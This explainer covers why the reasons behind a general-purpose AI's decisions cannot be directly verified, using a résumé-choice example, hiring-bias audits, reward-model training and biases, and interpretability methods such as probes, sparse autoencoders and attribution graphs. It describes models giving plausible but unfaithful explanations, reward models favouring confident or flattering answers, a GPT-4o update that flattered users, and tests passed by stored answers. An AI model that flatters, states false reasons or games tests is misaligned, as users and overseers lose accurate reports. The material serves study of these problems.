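# The black box problem in general-purpose AI: why a system's internal route to a decision cannot be directly verified

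## What the black box problem is and what checking a decision would take

In artificial intelligence, the black box problem is the difficulty of establishing why a system produced a particular output. An engineer can record the system's inputs, its outputs, and every number it computed in between. That record does not translate the numbers into reasons, and researchers disagree about whether anyone can supply a translation that deserves full confidence. The problem affects most systems that learn from data, but it is most acute for general-purpose AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, defines general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a variety of tasks instead of one specialised function. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots and AI agents, are the best-known kind. The review lists the poor understanding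 of their inner workings among the technical obstacles to managing their risks.

### A choice between two applicants

Suppose an employer has two candidates left for a warehouse manager job, pastes the job advertisement and both résumés into a chatbot, and asks which person to interview. The model picks the second applicant and adds that she has "more relevant experience". This may not be why the model picked her, even though the explanation is fluent, fits her résumé, and might well have been written by a human recruiter.

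Several different computations could have produced that sentence. The network may have compared each applicant's past duties with the advertisement. It may have responded to her name, to the fact that her résumé came last, or to phrases in it that echoed the advertisement. "More relevant experience" is a common thing to write after a hiring choice, so the model could produce the phrase in any of these cases. Researchers call an explanation faithful, rather than merely plausible, if it names what caused the decision.

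Current language models will explain any choice, at any length, but it is an open question whether the explanations are true. They therefore don't fit neatly into a contrast Whitney Legge (2026) draws when introducing the black box problem for Stanford's business school. Legge writes that people can explain their thinking when asked, while AI mostly cannot.

Hiring is a realistic concern because employers increasingly use language models for it. Researchers can test the models with a method from labour economics, submitting pairs of résumés that differ only in the name and comparing the outcomes. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) tested five models using 60 résumés in a Japanese format and 12 pairs of names. The models favoured women. Removing the name eliminated nearly all of the effect, but an instruction to be gender-neutral made no meaningful difference. Removing names is not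 always enough, though. In *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), models compared anonymised résumés that still contained subtle sociocultural markers. When the models compared résumés two at a time, those with the markers of Chinese men had an average rank of 1.32, and those with the markers of Indian candidates averaged about 6.6.

Audits like these show that a name or a marker shifted choices across many résumés. They don't show what happened in any one choice or describe the route, the causal sequence of internal computations from an input to a decision. Finding that out requires examining what the network computes as it processes a prompt.

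### From prompt to answer

A general-purpose model is one trained network that people use for an open-ended range of tasks. The network amounts to a very long calculation in stages, which engineers call layers. Before the calculation starts, software cuts the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each token with a list of numbers. Each layer takes the numbers from the layer before it and computes new ones. The basic unit, by loose analogy with the brain, goes by the name of "neuron", and what it does is simple:

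a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The x's are the incoming numbers. The w's are weights and b is a constant. Training sets them all, and they then stay the same for every prompt. The function f is a simple fixed rule, such as turning negative sums into zero. The result, a, is an activation. Activations exist only while the network processes a particular input, and a different résumé gives different ones.

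Most current models are transformers, whose layers also contain an "attention" step. For each token, this step computes how much to draw on the other tokens in the text, so a line halfway down a résumé can affect how the network processes a question at the end. After the last layer, the network produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text, and runs the calculation again to get the next one.

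The model therefore generates its stated reason token by token, using the same process that had just named the second applicant. Nothing in that process forces the later tokens to describe the computation behind the earlier ones. Many recent models also write out some working before they answer, called a chain of thought, and they generate it in the same way.

Training, rather than a programmer, sets the weights, adjusting them step by step until the outputs improve. The resulting standards of judgement are patterns in the weights that nobody wrote down. Llama 3.3 70B, one of the five models in the Japanese experiment, has 70 billion weights. A person reading one per second would need about 2,200 years to finish, and would learn nothing about the warehouse job from doing so.

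The employer uses a product built around a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes the model (such as GPT-5) from the system (ChatGPT), which combines several models with a chat interface, content filters and web access. These other components can also affect a decision. When the researchers in Japan's case added a privacy filter to remove names, it clashed with GPT-4o's content filter, and 42% of requests ended in a refusal. Much of the surrounding software is conventional code that an engineer can read, but the network can't be read that way.

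### Where the term comes from and what it covers

The phrase "black box" comes from electrical engineering. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby gave it a chapter in his textbook *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). An engineer is given a sealed box and has to deduce what is inside by applying any voltage to its input terminals and observing the output. Engineers sometimes faced this problem in practice, as when a secret bomb-sight broke down and someone had to decide, without opening it, whether to send it back for repair or scrap it. The investigator's only data are a log of inputs and outputs over time. Ashby concluded that all obtainable knowledge of the box comes from re-coding that log.

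When a language model runs on its developer's own computers, the developer can log every activation, so the model is not sealed in this way. The name "black box" has stuck partly because people now use it for several different obstacles. Jenna Burrell distinguished three in 2016, and *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) discusses her division alongside later ones.

One obstacle is secrecy, when a system's owner does not let outsiders see it. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin describes a program that courts use to estimate the likelihood of reoffending as a black box of this kind, although its documentation indicates that it is not too complex to understand. A court order or a contract could give outsiders access to it. Another obstacle is lack of expertise, which an observer can overcome by taking a programming course or hiring a specialist.

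Even an expert with full access to a large network faces the black box problem, because the network's billions of small multiplications do not match the steps of human reasoning. Longo and Kudina (2026) point out in *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations* that disclosing code does not guarantee that anyone can make sense of it.

Longo and Kudina think the black box metaphor does harm because it suggests that everything politically important about an algorithm is hidden inside it. They note that gig workers learn to exploit surge pricing in ride-hailing apps without seeing the algorithm. This is a fair point about what people can do with a system they don't understand, but it is little help to the first applicant, who wants to know whether he lost because of his name.

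Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, distinguish systems that are opaque in practice, because they are too big for anyone to work through, from systems that are opaque in principle, because no human is in a position to understand them. They hold that virtually every machine-learning system with a large training set is opaque in both ways, to its developers as much as to its users. However, their definition of "in principle" is rather broad, since it includes cases where the relevant mathematics is not yet known, which research could change.

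The philosopher Anders Søgaard distinguishes the question of why a network gives a particular output for a particular input from the question of why training on the data gave the weights their values. Answering either could leave the other unanswered. In the job example, the employer who wants to check "more relevant experience" is asking the first question.

### What it would take to check the reason

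To verify how a system reached a decision, a checker needs an explanation in terms people can understand, evidence that it identifies the real cause, and evidence that it leaves out nothing important.

An explanation has to be specific enough to test before anyone can check it. "More relevant experience" is too vague, because it could mean more years in a similar post, a greater overlap of duties, or more recent work. A better version, which could be tested and found false, would be that the network computed how far each applicant's past duties overlap with those in the advertisement, and that the larger overlap produced the choice.

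Finding an activation that rises and falls with the overlap does not show that it caused the choice, because a network may compute a quantity without using it in the decision at hand. The checker has to change the activation and see whether the choice changes as the claim predicts, which researchers call an intervention. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) describes interventions on four models. Researchers found patterns in the models' activations that correlated with race and gender, and removing them while the models assessed candidates brought measured bias below 2.4% in every case. This is good evidence that something in those patterns had been influencing the decisions, but it does not show what else influenced them.

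Completeness is the hardest of the three to show. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the choice depends on a simple sum, and a positive total favours the second applicant. Her experience adds 2, her name adds 3, and a gap in her employment subtracts 4, so the total is 1 and she wins. Without her experience, the total would be −1 and she would lose, so the stated reason, "more relevant experience", passes the test for a real cause. But without her name, the total would be −2, so the stated reason is true but omits the larger influence of her name. Real networks rarely combine influences by simple addition, which makes such an omission harder to spot.

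Ashby's book illustrates a missing variable with a pendulum. An experimenter records its angle every quarter of a second. In the first run, a reading of 10° is followed by one of −24°. The experimenter then draws the pendulum aside to 10° and releases it, and the next reading is +3°. The same angle has led to two different results, so the angle alone does not determine the next reading. Adding the angular velocity removes the contradiction. The same test works on the job decision. If applicants with equal overlap of duties get different verdicts, and chance in the choice of tokens does not explain the difference, something besides overlap is affecting the decision. Finding that every case so far agrees with the claim is weaker evidence, because a missing variable may not have varied yet.

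All of this evidence is indirect. Direct verification would mean reading the reasons for a decision from the record of the computation, without any inference that could be wrong. This is nearly possible for a scoring program that a person wrote by hand. A line of code that adds ten points for each year of warehouse work both states the criterion and applies it. By contrast, a network's log might contain the activation 0.83 at a certain position in layer 40. The number is exact, but the idea that it represents relevant experience is a hypothesis. Somebody formed it by looking at the inputs that make the number rise, and testing more inputs could show it to be wrong.

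Researchers may still be able to infer the route correctly, as doctors often do when they infer a disease from symptoms and scans. But doctors can sometimes check their inference against a biopsy, and much of the dispute is about whether a comparable check exists for a neural network.

### Why generality makes it harder

A network that does a single job can also be opaque, but someone checking a bank's loan classifier usually has some advantages. The input is a fixed list of perhaps twenty fields, and the checker can vary them one at a time. The task has a written definition, such as predicting default within two years, and the bank eventually learns which borrowers defaulted. The network also does nothing else, so any structure found inside it probably relates to loans.

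None of this is available in the warehouse case. The input is free text, and anything in it might affect the decision, including a name, a hobby, a typing error, the order of the résumés, or a remark from earlier in the conversation. A checker can't test every possible factor because there is no end to them. There is also no agreed standard to compare the computation with, because the employer asked whom to interview without specifying the task further, and no document defines "relevant" for the model or sets how much weight a gap in employment should have.

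The model that processed the two résumés uses the same weights to translate poems and correct spreadsheets, so an interpretation of its activations that fits one task may fail on another. A pattern that looks like "experience" in résumés may have a different function in medical notes, or may be part of something broader, such as a general tendency to favour whatever is longer or more confident. Behavioural tests have a similar problem. Performance in tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evaluation gap".

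A checker's findings can go out of date when the model is replaced. Wood and Rebera observe that developers may retrain a system within months or weeks, before anyone has finished reviewing the old version. The new version may behave quite differently. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested fourteen models, from GPT-3.5 to recent ones, on 24,024 paired job postings each. They found that the direction of hiring bias had reversed between generations. An employer who assumed that a newer model shared its predecessor's bias could therefore have had the direction wrong.

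Researchers have responded to the problem in four main ways. Those who work on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out a network's computation from its weights and activations, think they can trace its route to a decision. Sceptics accept that the resulting explanations can be useful but deny that anyone can conclusively verify them. Others think a model can report its own reasoning, in its chain of thought or in answer to questions, accurately enough for people to rely on it. A fourth group would stop trying to trace the route and instead test the results, or use a model simple enough for a person to understand.

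## How training turns examples into criteria that nobody wrote

The weights that processed the two résumés began as random numbers. Developers chose the network's architecture, the training examples and a measure of success, and the training process then adjusted the weights. Emmanuel Ameisen, who studies the internals of language models at the AI company Anthropic, said on a podcast from the publisher O'Reilly that such models are "almost grown".

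### Prediction, error and correction

The first stage is pretraining, in which the network predicts the next token of existing text. Suppose the text is a reference letter containing the words "she has five years of warehouse experience". Given everything up to "warehouse", the network might assign "experience" a probability of 0.2. The usual measure of error, the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability of the token that actually came next:

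loss = −ln(0.2) ≈ 1.61

A probability of 1 would have made the loss zero.

The software then computes the gradient, a list with one number for every weight. Each number is a slope: how steeply the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly and the others stayed put. The backpropagation algorithm obtains all the slopes in one backward pass through the layers. Every weight then moves a short distance in the direction that lowers the loss:

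new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope

If the slope for a weight is −2 and the learning rate is 0.0001, the weight goes up by 0.0002. All the other weights change by their own amounts in the same step, and "experience" becomes slightly more probable in this context. In practice, the software averages the slopes over a batch of text before each step and repeats the cycle over trillions of tokens.

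No step in this cycle involves a rule about hiring. But a network predicts better if its weights capture regularities in the text, and the text includes a great deal about who got which job. A network that has learned what recruiters usually write and whom they usually choose can better predict how an email continues after "we went with the second candidate because". Learning these patterns lowers the loss whether they reflect sound judgment or prejudice.

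Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, contrast next-token prediction on unlabelled text with the older practice of training a network for one task, such as translation, on annotated examples. Next-token prediction surprised the field by producing networks that can handle a vast range of tasks. It also means nobody can point to the part of the training data that taught the model to compare applicants.

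### Training on ratings and automatic scores

A pretrained network continues text, which is not the same as answering a question. Developers therefore train it further on example conversations in which the reply follows the user's instructions, and then usually on scores for its own replies.

People cannot score millions of answers by hand, so developers build a reward model. Raters see a prompt with two answers and mark the better one. The reward model, usually a language model modified to output a single number, learns to give the preferred answer the higher number. The main model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and gradient steps make the high-scoring ones more probable. Both the raters and the reward model judge finished text, so an answer with a convincing reason can earn the same score whether or not the reason is true.

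For mathematics and programming, training can use an automatic score, such as whether the final answer matches a known solution or whether a program passes its tests. Someone wrote this criterion and anyone can read it, but it doesn't determine how the network meets it. If the tests try a function on three inputs, a program that stores those three answers passes, and so does a general solution.

### One comparison and two weights

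A deliberately tiny reward model is enough to show how a standard can form that no rater intended. It scores an answer on two features:

score = w₁ × accuracy + w₂ × length

Accuracy is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Length is 0 for a short answer, 1 for a medium one and 2 for a long one. Both weights start at 0. The training data consist of one comparison. The raters preferred a correct medium-length answer, (1, 1), to an incorrect short one, (0, 0), because the first was correct.

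Reward models usually turn scores into predicted preferences with the Bradley–Terry formula, which *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) sets out in this form:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(score of A − score of B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The function σ squeezes any difference into the range from 0 to 1. Here both answers score 0, so the predicted preference is σ(0) = 0.5, a coin toss. Taking −ln(P) as the loss, a gradient step changes the weights by

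learning rate × (1 − P) × (features of the preferred answer − features of the rejected one)

With a learning rate of 1, that comes to 1 × 0.5 × (1, 1), and the new weights are (0.5, 0.5). Length now counts as much as accuracy. The raters cared only about accuracy, but the formula contains only the difference between the two answers, which differed as much in length as in accuracy.

The reward model now scores two new answers. A correct short one, (1, 0), gets 0.5, and an incorrect long one, (0, 2), gets 1.0, so the model ranks the incorrect answer higher. Repeating the original comparison doesn't fix this, because each repetition raises both weights by the same amount.

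The next stage of training can magnify the mistake. Developers normally include a penalty that keeps the main model close to its earlier behaviour. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the formula for the ideal result of such training:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(score/β)

The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. If the main model was equally likely to write either answer and β is 0.1, a half-point error in the reward model makes the incorrect long answer e⁵, or about 148, times as probable as the correct short one. The trained model will then almost always write the long answer rather than the short one.

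### What a log of training contains

A developer could record everything in this example: the comparison, the two scores, the predicted preference, the slopes, and the weights before and after. The log would show that w₁ and w₂ each rose by 0.5, but it would not contain a criterion. The same is true of a large model, although its log would be enormous.

A reader can work out the criterion in the two-weight model only because the inputs are labeled "accuracy" and "length". A real reward model receives tokens, and its weights, often billions of them, have no labels. The comparison data don't show the criterion either, because they record which answer the raters chose but not why.

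A large network acquires a criterion over many training steps rather than at a single moment. Each step depends on the values all the weights had reached by then, and thousands of later steps may strengthen or weaken its effect. If someone searched the training log for the point at which a model began to favour applicants without employment gaps, they would probably find a great many updates that each contributed a little.

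### Why the same examples fit several criteria

Collecting better comparisons can correct one error and introduce another. Suppose the raters now compare the two answers that the toy model got wrong, and prefer the correct short one, (1, 0), to the incorrect long one, (0, 2). One more step at the same learning rate moves the weights to about (1.122, −0.745), and the model now ranks the answers correctly in both comparisons. But the weight on length is now negative, so a correct long answer, (1, 2), scores about −0.37, below an incorrect short one, which scores 0.

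Any weights with w₁ + w₂ greater than 0 and w₁ greater than 2w₂ will rank both pairs correctly. These include (1, 0), which counts only accuracy, (1, 0.4), which also rewards length, and (1, −0.9), which penalizes length heavily, so the two comparisons aren't enough to distinguish between these criteria.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this problem underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on fresh test examples from the same source as the training data. Their first example is a simple epidemic model. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at a rate equal to the transmission rate minus 1/D, where D is the number of days a person stays infectious. A transmission rate of 0.5 with 5 infectious days and a rate of 0.4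 with 10 days both give growth of 0.3 a day, so both fit the same early case counts. In their simulation, settings that matched the early data equally well predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart.

They found the same thing in neural networks by retraining them with a different random seed, the number that fixes chance elements such as the starting weights. In a test close to the hiring case, they produced 100 versions of BERT, an early language model from Google, from five pretraining runs, each followed by twenty separate rounds of further training. Each version rated how similar two sentences are. All did about equally well on the ordinary test, where their ratings had correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 with human ratings. The researchers then checked whether each version rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and did the same for other professions.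 The correlation between these leanings and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. The design and the data were the same throughout, so an employer could not have learned from the ordinary score which version leaned more on gender.

Researchers also trained ten copies of a network to detect eye disease in retinal photographs, changing only the random start of the final training stage. The copies' accuracy varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test.

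These historical figures don't measure current systems, but the ambiguity persists in reward models. Lamparth and colleagues explain that many reward functions fit the same preference data, and that a larger sample does not remove the problem. A feature that only occurs alongside quality can look exactly like one that is part of it.

Sometimes the training data also favour the wrong criterion. In 2019, Winkler and colleagues reported that a network for diagnosing skin cancer from photographs relied heavily on ink marks that surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions, a case that D'Amour and colleagues also discuss. The marks predicted cancer in the training images, perhaps better than the skin did, because the doctor who drew them may have known things that the photograph did not show. A network that ignored the ink would have scored worse. The marks would be missing in actual use, because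 the network is supposed to help with the judgement that they record. Researchers call such a criterion a shortcut. Somebody could see the ink, but a shortcut in a résumé might be a turn of phrase that nobody would think to look for.

### What reward models in use have learned to prefer

Recent tests of working reward models have found both faults of the toy example. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) examined five openly available reward models, four of them at or near the state of the art. To test the effect of length, they measured how often each model scored a correct answer to a school mathematics question above an incorrect one. The correct answer came in a concise version, averaging 171 words, and a padded version of 477 words. An older model scored the correct answer higher far more often when it was padded. Several newer models did so less often, and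 even tended to score concise incorrect answers above padded correct ones. Their developers had overcorrected when they curated the training data to remove the bias toward long answers.

Fein and colleagues found problems besides length. They took questions on which a reward model had scored the right answer highest and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then favoured the user's suggestion in 24% to 63% of cases. All five models also tended to score a blunt wrong answer above the same answer prefaced with "I'm not entirely sure", and their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer was the hesitant one. Probably no rater set out to reward false confidence, but raters may have seen many comparisons in which the more confident answer was also the better one.

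Part of a reward model's criterion forms before raters are involved. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian (2025) used ten open reward models to score every possible one-token answer. Models with similar training objectives differed substantially, and the models tended to overvalue common tokens. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, a reward model built on Google's Gemma gave its top scores to variants of "Love", while one built on Meta's Llama gave them to variants of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

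A follow-up by Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found the pattern across all ten models. Compared with models built on Gemma, those built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher and words about relationships lower. The pretrained networks' word probabilities already showed the same split. When the researchers trained their own reward models with identical data and settings, the difference reappeared and proved hard to remove. One-word answers are very different from normal use, so the size of the effect on a hiring recommendation is unknown. But the finding weakens the idea that a reward model contains only what its raters put into it.

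All of these are open models. The reward models behind the leading commercial chatbots are private, so outsiders depend on what the companies choose to publish. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has described two failures. In April 2025 it updated its GPT-4o model and found that the new version flattered users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy*, the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with other changes. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

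The other failure came in 2026, when ChatGPT began to mention goblins and gremlins, especially for users who had picked its "Nerdy" personality. OpenAI compared training outputs that contained such words with outputs that did not, as Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us* reports, and found that one reward signal scored the creature answers higher than otherwise similar ones. By then the habit had spread beyond the "Nerdy" setting. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* adds that the company removed the signal and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it showed the habit too. OpenAI had full access to its own training process and still learned of this criterion from the outputs. Software can search outputs for the word "goblin", but it could not find a slight preference for one kind of career history that way.

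A bias can be hard to remove cleanly even after it has been found. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small language model against one of the leading open reward models and subtracted points for every token of length. Answers became shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and became less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Neither of these two changes occurred without the length penalty, so the penalty caused them. Their explanation is that length and confidence are correlated, so when training can no longer raise the score through length, it raises it through confidence instead. The experiment used one small model in one set-up, so it is weak evidence of how common the effect is. Perhaps more troubling, none of the 30 published works they surveyed on removing such biases reported the evidence needed to show that the bias had gone and had not just moved. They prove that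 a test on a fixed set of answers cannot supply that evidence, because the substitute bias appears only in the answers that the main model writes after training against the corrected reward.

### A network whose method researchers recovered

Researchers have worked out in detail the procedure that some networks learned. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) presents the best-known case, a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers from 0 to 112 and gives the remainder after division by 113. For 100 + 20, the sum is 120, so the answer is 7. The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible questions (113 × 113) and kept the rest for testing.

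The network soon answered every training question correctly and almost no others, which suggests that it had memorised the answers. Test accuracy stayed low for thousands more passes through the data, then rose sharply to nearly 100% after about 10,000 passes. Researchers call such a delayed jump grokking.

Inspecting the finished weights, the team found wave patterns throughout, and from these they reconstructed the method. The network treats each number as a position on a circle and adds by rotating. A number n corresponds to a turn of n/113 of the circle, so 100 followed by 20 makes one full turn plus 7/113, which is the position of 7. In the network's arithmetic, a number a enters as the pair cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w is a frequency that determines how many times the numbers wrap around the circle. The middle of the network combines the two inputs with a school trigonometric identity:

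cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

The network computes the matching sine in a similar way. Its last part then scores every candidate answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right remainder.

With only one slow frequency, neighbouring candidates would score almost the same. The network uses five frequencies, which wrap the numbers around the circle 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times. At the correct answer, all five cosines equal 1. If the cosines were weighted equally, the correct answer would score 5 and a candidate off by one would score about −2.

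The network was trained by gradient steps on pairs of numbers and their right answers, with no instruction about circles or trigonometry. The researchers' interventions give strong evidence that it uses this method. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output made the loss much worse, and removing all five reduced the network to guessing. Removing everything except the five slightly improved its performance. The account isn't quite complete, because a single frequency explained most of a neuron's behaviour for 433 of the 512 neurons, but the other 79 fit this pattern less well.

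Once they knew the network's method, Nanda and colleagues measured how well saved versions from earlier in training did with only the five key frequencies, and how much worse they did without them. Both measures began to shift after about 1,400 passes, long before test accuracy moved. From then until about pass 9,400, the trigonometric method was developing alongside the memorised answers. Test accuracy jumped when the network lost the memorised answers. The training procedure included weight decay, which constantly pushes weights to be smaller, and the trigonometric method needs less weight than the memorised answers do. Without weight decay or something like it, test accuracy never jumped.

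A criterion can form gradually while the usual test score gives no sign of it. However, the team could define their measures only after decoding the finished network, because they had to know which five frequencies to look for. They say they have no general way to predict when the test score will jump.

Later work has added some of the theory. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts how changing the training settings led networks to learn different mechanisms even on this task, but argues that a common abstract algorithm underlies them. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes how the wave patterns emerge from random starting weights through a process it compares to a lottery.

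Several things made the decoding possible. The researchers could run the network on all 12,769 questions and check their account against every one. By the dimensions they give, the network has roughly 230,000 weights, and Llama 3.3 70B has about 300,000 times as many. A single circuit, or set of connected parts that work together, solved the whole task, and understanding it still took a lot of manual effort. Larger models use many circuits for much harder tasks, and one neuron may help represent several unrelated concepts. The mathematics also suited the problem. Waves show up clearly under a Fourier transform, a standard technique for splitting a signal into frequencies, but *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) points out that this tool is specific to modular addition. Mathematicians had also long known that rotation around a circle is a way to add with remainders. Researchers have no comparable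 theory of relevant experience from which to work out what pattern to look for in the weights of the model that chose the second applicant.

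## The view that the route can be read from inside the network

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability agree that nobody yet knows how a model's weights represent "relevant experience", but they expect to find out by experiment. A developer can record every activation in a network, repeat a run exactly, change one number, and run it again, which no neuroscientist can do with a living brain. The network computes its preference between the two applicants from those numbers and nothing else, so the route must be somewhere in the record, and these researchers see working it out as an ordinary scientific problem.

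In TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries*, Chris Olah, a cofounder of Anthropic and one of the field's pioneers, says the aim is to find the algorithms that training has embedded in the models. His colleague Emmanuel Ameisen compares the work to biology in the O’Reilly podcast. He describes finding a part of the model that responds in certain contexts, switching it off, and checking whether the model stops doing what he thought that part did. He adds that people study mice this way, though nobody would analyse an ordinary program like that.

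Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in April 2025 that outsiders are right to be concerned about how little developers understand their own systems. *Tracing Thought in Language Models* quotes him calling this lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". The policy writer Dean Ball sees a precedent in the steam engine. He points out in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* that steam engines worked for a long time before anyone understood the mechanics, and that the effort to understand them produced thermodynamics.

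The optimists can also point to some results. The modular-addition network turned out to use a method that a mathematician would recognise. Networks trained on photographs develop edge detectors in their early layers, similar to the edge-responsive cells that the neuroscientists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found in the visual cortex. If training keeps producing similar structures, what researchers learn from one network should help them understand the next.

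These researchers think they can test a reading of the network until it deserves confidence, though it would still fall short of direct verification. People in the field disagree about how much of a network they will be able to read. Ball quotes Olah as saying that a large fraction of what is in neural networks may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

### Probes

The simplest method, a linear probe, looks for one concept the researcher has chosen beforehand. It takes activations from many labelled texts and produces a direction, a list of numbers that sets how much each activation counts as evidence for the concept. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* explains the idea with a network of three neurons and the concept of a cat.

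A researcher could do the same for warehouse experience. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that three activations average (0.8, 0.1, 0.4) on résumés that mention warehouse work and (0.2, 0.1, 0.1) on résumés that don't. Subtracting the second list from the first gives the direction (0.6, 0, 0.3), and the probe scores any new résumé by

score = 0.6a₁ + 0a₂ + 0.3a₃

The average résumé with warehouse work scores 0.60 and the average one without it scores 0.15. A new résumé with activations (0.7, 0.9, 0.2) scores 0.48, so the probe groups it with the résumés that include warehouse work.

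But the direction the probe found may correspond to something else, such as résumé length, if people with warehouse experience also tend to write longer résumés. A high score also doesn't show that the network uses the information. Showing this requires an intervention, such as the hiring study's removal of the patterns for race and gender.

Because someone has to supply the labels, a probe can't find a criterion that nobody has thought of.

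### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

To find unexpected criteria, researchers wanted a list of all the concepts a network represents. They first examined neurons one at a time, but many had no single clear meaning. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes the best-known case, a neuron in an image model that responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron with several apparently unrelated meanings polysemantic.

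Their leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction across several neurons and letting the directions overlap. Two activations are enough to hold three concepts:

- forklifts: (1, 0)
- payroll: (−0.5, 0.87)
- poetry: (−0.5, −0.87)

These directions are spaced evenly around a circle. A text about forklifts alone produces the activations (1, 0). The reading for each concept is found by multiplying each activation by the matching number in the concept's direction and adding the results. This gives 1 for forklifts and −0.5 each for payroll and poetry. If negative readings count as zero, the method correctly identifies forklifts as the only concept present. Yet neither neuron stands for a single concept, and the first neuron's activation changes with all three.

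The scheme is less accurate when several concepts occur together. A text about both forklifts and payroll gives (0.5, 0.87), and the readings for both concepts are about 0.5 instead of 1. The interference gets worse with more concepts. In Astral Codex Ten's example, which packs five concepts into two neurons, the combination of "dog" and "heart" can look like "apple". Superposition therefore works best when only a few concepts are active at once.

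A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller-purpose network that tries to undo the packing. It takes in activations from a great many texts, without labels, and gives out a dictionary of directions, which researchers call features. For each set of activations x, it looks for a description of this form:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

The d's are the directions in the dictionary, and there are usually many more of them than there are neurons. The f's are the strengths of the features on this particular text, none of them negative and nearly all of them zero, and b is a constant. Training adjusts the dictionary to reduce

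loss = (size of the reconstruction error)² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term penalises an inaccurate description and the second penalises a long one. The researcher chooses λ, which sets the balance between them.

The features in the dictionary start out unlabeled. A person or another language model reads the texts that strongly activate a feature and proposes a label. Researchers can then test the label by intervening on the feature. TIME describes the most famous such intervention, in which Anthropic boosted a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge inside its model Claude. Claude then kept mentioning the bridge in its answers, even when it was irrelevant, until the researchers reversed the change.

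However, the loss favors short and accurate descriptions, and these don't have to use the same units as the network. Suppose the network has two features, "warehouse" and "manager", each of length 1 and at right angles to each other. A text with both at full strength adds 2λ to the loss. A dictionary with one entry for "warehouse manager" could describe the same activations with a single strength of √2, which adds only 1.41λ. If the two features often occur together, merging them can lower the loss, so training may merge them even if later layers of the network use them separately.

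The early excitement faded. According to a later Astral Codex Ten article, by 2024 and 2025 different teams were getting different feature maps from the same model, and features that had looked precise turned out to be vague. A supposed "God" feature might respond to any text that was faintly religious or awe-inspiring, and sometimes to unrelated text. For practical jobs such as lie detection, researchers generally did no better with the maps than with simpler methods.

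### Attribution graphs

Even a perfect list of features would leave out how one feature leads to another, which is part of the route. In March 2025 Anthropic published two papers on a technique that traces these connections using attribution graphs. Each graph shows the features that were active when a trained model responded to one prompt, with arrows for their influence on each other and on the answer.

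The researchers first train a substitute for the neurons in the model's layers. The substitute receives the same numbers as the neurons and learns to predict their output, but it does so through sparse features. For the prompt in question, the researchers also hold the attention pattern fixed, meaning that each token draws on the other tokens exactly as it did in the original run. The direct influence of one feature on another is then a simple product:

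influence of A on B = strength of A × weight of the connection from A to B

A feature with strength 2 and a connection of weight 0.5 to the next feature adds 1 to that feature's input. Software computes all these products and discards the small ones. Researchers then group the remaining features by meaning.

Their standard example is the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude completed with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, the word "capital" activated features that promote naming a capital, and the two groups together promoted "Austin". A memorised association between Dallas and Austin could have produced the same answer. To test their account, the researchers replaced the Texas features in the original model with features for California, and the model answered "Sacramento".

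The graph also contained a weaker, direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the two-step route was real but not the only one.

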